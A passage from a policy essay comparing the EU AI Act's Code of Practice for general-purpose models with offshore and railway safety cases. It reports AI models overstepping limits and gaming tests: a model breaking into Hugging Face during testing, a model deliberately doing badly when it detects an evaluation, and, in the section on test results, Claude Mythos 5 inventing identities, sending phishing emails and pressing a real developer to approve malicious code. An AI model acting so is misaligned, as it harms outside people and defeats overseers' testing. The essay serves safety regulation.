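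This is the hardest of the four mismatches to remove by changing the Code alone. Signatories could promise not to launch a model until the AI Office had responded to their Framework, but a developer could avoid the promise by not signing. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to make it unlawful for every developer to operate without acceptance.

### Outside checks are conditional

An offshore verification scheme must remain in effect "while the installation remains in existence". It specifies what the verifier will examine and how often. The Code requires outside evaluators only as part of a full assessment, and it allows exceptions even then.

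In practice, the difference is smaller than this suggests. Material changes and the six-monthly updates both call for a new assessment, so outside evaluators should fairly regularly examine a model that keeps improving. The railways also lack continuous verification of this kind. The assessment body examines significant changes. Outside the mainline, an independent competent person must verify new equipment before it enters service if it could create a significant safety risk. After that, checks are left to the operator's own management system and ORR's inspectors.

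Under the Code, developers also give independent researchers free access to a model after launch, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The researchers can study the model's written reasoning, if it produces any, and a version with the fewest safeguards. If they follow the developer's published disclosure rules, the developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The public could therefore learn more from them than from an offshore verifier, who reports to the operator.

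But nobody has to use this access. A verifier must examine the fire pumps on schedule, even if they worked perfectly last time. Researchers choose their own subjects, and most would rather discover a surprising new ability than confirm every month that a filter is still on.

Somebody needs to do the routine job of checking that the safeguards around a model are in place. Testing the model would not have revealed that Anthropic's contractors were using it without the bioweapon filters, because the filters were separate from the model, which was working normally. A verifier who had a list of every route into the model, and was told to try a forbidden question on each one monthly, would probably have found the gap in the first month.

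The Code comes closest to this in its security rules, where Appendix 4.5 calls for regular independent reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A redraft could extend this to safety. Each developer would list the safeguards its justification depends on, as an offshore operator lists its safety-critical elements, and an independent person would check them at fixed intervals for as long as anyone could use the model. The checks would have to include versions that only staff, contractors or outside testers can use, because those are the most likely to run without the usual safeguards.

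## Where the comparison fails because a model is not an installation

Even if the EU adopted all of those changes, a Model Report would still describe a model rather than an installation. An oil platform stands in one place and does the work its designers planned, whereas one AI model can run inside thousands of products at once and do things its developer never tested. Railway engineers deal with milder forms of some of these problems, and their methods help up to a point.

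### One model in many places

An offshore safety case covers a specific place, and the duty holder has to consider the weather and the seabed there. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, moving a production platform to a new location always counts as a material change, so the authority has to accept a revised case.

A developer cannot write a new Model Report for every place where its model runs. The same model might summarise patients' records for a clinic, answer a bank's customers and run commands on a software company's computers. Each organisation adds its own instructions and tools. The Code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues covers models, not the products built with them. Developers should still take account of those products as far as they can reasonably foresee them, and they have to explain their assumptions in the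 Model Report.

Suppliers of railway equipment also sell to customers whose tracks they have never seen, which is why they pass on conditions of use. Van Gulijk, Bearfield and Thomas write in *Security/Safety Assessment with the Staircase Model* that train manufacturers adapt one basic design for many customers, and that nobody can define every safety requirement at the outset because the hazards depend on how each customer uses the train. They propose a series of four safety cases, starting before the contract and ending with one for operation and maintenance, so that companies that know the setting complete the argument the manufacturer began.

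According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the AI Act also requires developers to give *downstream providers*, the companies that build a model into their own products, enough documentation for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, technical instructions and information about the training data. The list does not include test results, known failures or the conditions under which the Model Report's justification would no longer hold.

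If a downstream provider asks for further information it needs, developers that have signed the Code's separate transparency chapter must supply it, normally within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. xAI did not sign that chapter, so its customers can rely only on the general duty in the Act.

These documents bind the downstream provider much less than a railway supplier's conditions bind a railway. At the imaginary junction, the railway company had to show that its track circuits met the supplier's one-second condition, and an independent body examined the evidence. A developer can cut off a customer that breaks its acceptable use policy, but a company that connects a model to its payment software does not generally have to show anyone that the developer's tests covered this use. The European Commission says that a company that modifies a model becomes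 a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Adding a tool uses no computing power for training, so the company does not take on the developer's duties either.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, are closer to the railway arrangement. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company that provides such a system and the company that supplies the model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. If somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell them about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out that change. But a product can contribute to a large cyberattack without being classed as high-risk.

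The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) helps a company that did not get the information it was due, but it does not help a developer whose customer ignores such information.

New rules could fix much of this by requiring developers to write specific safety conditions, such as "a person must approve every payment", and requiring downstream providers to show that they meet them. But conditions work only for people who want to avoid the harm. A railway that buys an axle counter wants to prevent collisions as much as the supplier does, whereas some users of a model want to attack somebody with it. If the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), these people can run their own copies, which the developer cannot take back.

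### Work that nobody can list

A safety case for a gas platform can state what the platform is for, but the owner of a mobile rig has a harder task because the safety case must cover every operation the rig can perform.

This is the closest offshore equivalent to a general-purpose model, and the owner can do it because physical limits keep the list short. If the valves that seal the well can hold 700 bar, the owner knows the rig must not drill into a reservoir at 1,000 bar. The rig's safety case also does not have to cover the details of each well. The company in charge of the well sends those to the authority separately, normally at least 21 days before drilling starts.

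The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its lack of such limits. The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, describes a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of such a model probably cannot list every task it might perform.

It could list abilities instead. An appendix to the Code gives a non-exhaustive list of 14 kinds that might create systemic risk, including hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and tool use. This resembles a list of a rig's equipment more than a list of its operations, since the danger often comes from several abilities together. Fourteen abilities make 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. A tester who checked persuasion and hacking separately might never see a model persuade an employee to install a program it had written.

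The Code sensibly starts from the harm. For each risk they identify, developers write scenarios for how the harm could happen. Offshore law similarly defines a major accident mostly by its results, such as death or serious injury in a fire. A developer can ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon without listing every use of the model.

The scenarios can still be incomplete. An offshore safety case must demonstrate that the duty holder has identified *all* hazards that could cause a major accident. Engineers can be wrong about this, but they know where the gas is and what could ignite it. The Code instead requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which only makes sense if developers do not know everything their models can do. If the EU copied the offshore requirement into the Code, an honest developer could not claim to have met it. The developer could show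 that the risks in its scenarios were acceptable and describe how hard it had looked for others.

### Harm before the report is due

Offshore, the main danger begins at a moment everyone can identify. A production platform starts operating when the operator first drills a well that might release oil or gas, or first brings oil or gas on board, whichever is earlier. Builders can have accidents before then, but there is no oil or gas from the well to burn. The authority must have accepted the safety case by the time the platform starts operating.

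A model has no such moment. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that the European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large training run that creates it. The Model Report is due only when the developer places the model on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, according to the definitions published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

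The Act covers some internal uses of a model. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells, or in a way that affects people's rights. *Recital 97* of the Act exempts other purely internal uses, except that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

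A new model that checks customers' payments for fraud would therefore probably need a Model Report, even if no customer could talk to it, but a model that is only tested for hacking ability in a laboratory probably would not. The hardest case is a model that helps design its successor. The developer could call this research, but the work may be essential to the next product, and a model with access to the company's training computers could do a lot of damage.

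The AI Office does learn about a model early, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold or learning that it will. This notice resembles an offshore design notification but contains much less about the design. A redraft could require a safety argument at that stage, along the lines of OpenAI's proposal for training runs.

An offshore operator can test its fire pumps with seawater before any gas reaches the platform. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so the first test for a dangerous ability is also the first opportunity for the model to use it. The test environment must therefore be strong enough to contain abilities that nobody has measured yet. A developer could reduce the risk by starting with easy tests and few tools, and adding more only after each result. But the early tests would be the least likely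 to reveal what the model could do with better tools.

### Five years or eleven weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after 15 July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, at most eleven weeks later. A developer that kept up this pace would release new models more than 20 times between two five-yearly reviews of an offshore safety case. This is only one interval, and some developers release models less often, but a typical interval would have to be many times longer to come close to five years.

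The Code's deadlines look long compared with the eleven weeks between releases. Outside evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, or four weeks. If the developer delays the full Model Report by the permitted 15 business days, the AI Office receives it only eight weeks before the next release.

A Model Report might never get its six-monthly update, because the update is due only for a developer's most capable models. A developer that releases a model in July could release two more capable ones by January, while millions of people might still be using the first. The developer would still have to update the first model's report if something undermined its justification, but not routinely.

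Offshore reviews can be at most five years apart, and a platform's safety case can change several times between them. The computers that control modern trains may also need updates every month, according to van Gulijk and colleagues. At the junction, engineers could handle frequent updates by putting the security functions in a separate gateway and leaving the software that moves the points unchanged.

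That method depends on knowing what has changed. Engineers can compare two versions of an interlocking's software line by line and show that the code for the points is the same. When a developer trains a new model, nearly all of its parameters may be different, and nobody can tell from them whether its knowledge of biology has changed, so the developer has to test again. This is why the Code's rule on "similarly safe" models relies heavily on test scores.

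Pace is the easiest difference in this section to change, because developers choose it. A law that required acceptance before release would slow them down, at least in the EU, but it would not by itself produce experience with the new model. After five years, a platform's operator has a record of leaks, repairs and false alarms to use in the next review. A model that has been on sale for eleven weeks has a much shorter record, and most of what people learned from the previous model may not apply to it.

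### What test results can support

At the highest safety integrity level on the railways, a function that runs continuously should fail on average no more than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can work towards such a figure for a relay or a valve from the records of similar parts, and they can remove the part and inspect it. Offshore, the verifier examines and tests the equipment itself.

The contrast with AI is weaker for software. Van Gulijk and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately predict how often software mistakes will cause a failure. The usual remedy of building two independent systems helps less, because software teams tend to have the same skills and use similar methods. A signalling safety case therefore relies heavily on evidence about how people worked.

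This is a good reply, but a reader learns less about a model from evidence about how the work was done. The two-second wait at the junction came from a written requirement that a programmer implemented, so a reviewer could check each step. A model's ability to find weaknesses in other people's software comes from training on enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks, without anyone programming it directly. A company could run this training carefully and still be surprised by the result. The argument in a Model Report therefore rests mainly on *evaluations*, which are tests of what the finished model does.

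An evaluation shows the minimum a model can do, because the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, a problem called *under-elicitation*. One team might record a 20 per cent success rate in the network exercises, while another reaches 45 per cent with the same model by giving it better tools and more time. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which is sensible but hard to check. An engineer who needs a pipe to hold 100 bar can test it at 150, but testers of a model cannot be sure that they have tried harder than every future attacker.

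A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Code's glossary lists this under "deception" and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly. Developers must use the best available methods to reduce this risk. A steel wall can also perform differently on a platform than in a laboratory, for example because of poor installation, but it cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

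The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 illustrate another limit. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, a law firm's monthly summary, reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 cyber evaluation runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber filters, took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities, sent phishing emails and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. The security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and contained the incident in about an hour.

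About 8 per cent of the runs went wrong this way. If the testers had done only five of the 122, chosen at random, they would have had a 65 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. The totals combine models run under different conditions, so they do not give a failure rate for either, but they show how easily a small test could miss such behaviour.

Larger tests can still miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of similar tasks. It still has about a 5 per cent chance of never doing it in 300 independent runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If customers then gave it a million such tasks, it would do the dangerous thing about 10,000 times.

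In the institute's tests, realism also conflicted with safety. The agents reached a real developer outside the institute's network. A completely sealed environment would have protected that person, but would have been less like ordinary use and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as a test.

The Code's safety margin is meant to cover these errors, but a developer can only guess how large they are. Helpfully, the Code requires developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a model scores 45 per cent in a developer's tests and outsiders later reach 60 per cent with it, the developer should allow for an error of about 15 points next time. After enough models, this would give AI developers something like the failure records that engineers use. But the record would cover only earlier models, and a new model might be better at hiding what it can do.

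### Risks that several developers share

The offshore regulations cover cases where one installation makes another more dangerous. When the duty holders for a drilling rig and a production platform have to notify the authority that the two will work together, the work may not start if the authority objects. The duty holders can send a single notification that they have both agreed to. This works because each company knows who the other is and what the two installations will do together.

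People can combine AI models without telling anybody. A hacker might use one company's model to find a weakness in a program, a second company's model to write code that exploits it, and a third's to write the email that gets the code into an office. Each developer could truthfully report that its model had failed to carry out a whole attack. If the third company released its model last, the risk from the other two would rise that day, even though neither model had changed.

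The Code partly recognises this. It lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, and developers may study what competing models can do as part of their assessment. But a developer cannot test its model together with a competitor's unreleased one. A developer's duties can also depend on what others have published, because the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. That is reasonable for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it would be a poor general rule. Ten developers could each add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster and call that small, but together they would add a full point.

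Attackers make the calculation harder because they adapt after failed attempts, whereas the worst credible fire on a platform is no more likely to get through a wall because an earlier fire did not. Even if attempts to get round a model's filter are independent and only one in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is over 99 per cent. Whoever succeeds can then publish the method for everyone else.

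The railways have not fully solved this problem. Van Gulijk and colleagues write that traditional safety and reliability methods fail when people create risks deliberately. They also describe a conflict between safety, which improves when companies share what went wrong, and security, which often requires secrecy. If a developer published every successful attack on its filter, it would help other developers improve their defences, but it would also help attackers.

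One partial solution is to specify the attacker. For the security of the model itself, the Code describes outsiders roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer can test its defences against such a team, much as an operator designs for the worst credible fire. If AI models later let three criminals do the work of those ten professionals, the developer has to test again, even if it has changed nothing.

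A judgement about one model can therefore establish only that, given stated assumptions about other models and about attackers, the model adds an acceptable amount of risk and its safeguards work against a particular kind of attacker. The total risk from all the models on the market could still be unacceptable, and a developer could not tell from its own Model Report whether it is.

The AI Office is better placed to look at the total, because it receives the reports from all the Signatories. Uuk reported that it presented a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026. It could also compare the Model Reports step by step. In the hacking example, it might notice that one model was good at finding weaknesses, another at exploiting them and a third at writing the email,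 and ask all three developers to test for the combination.
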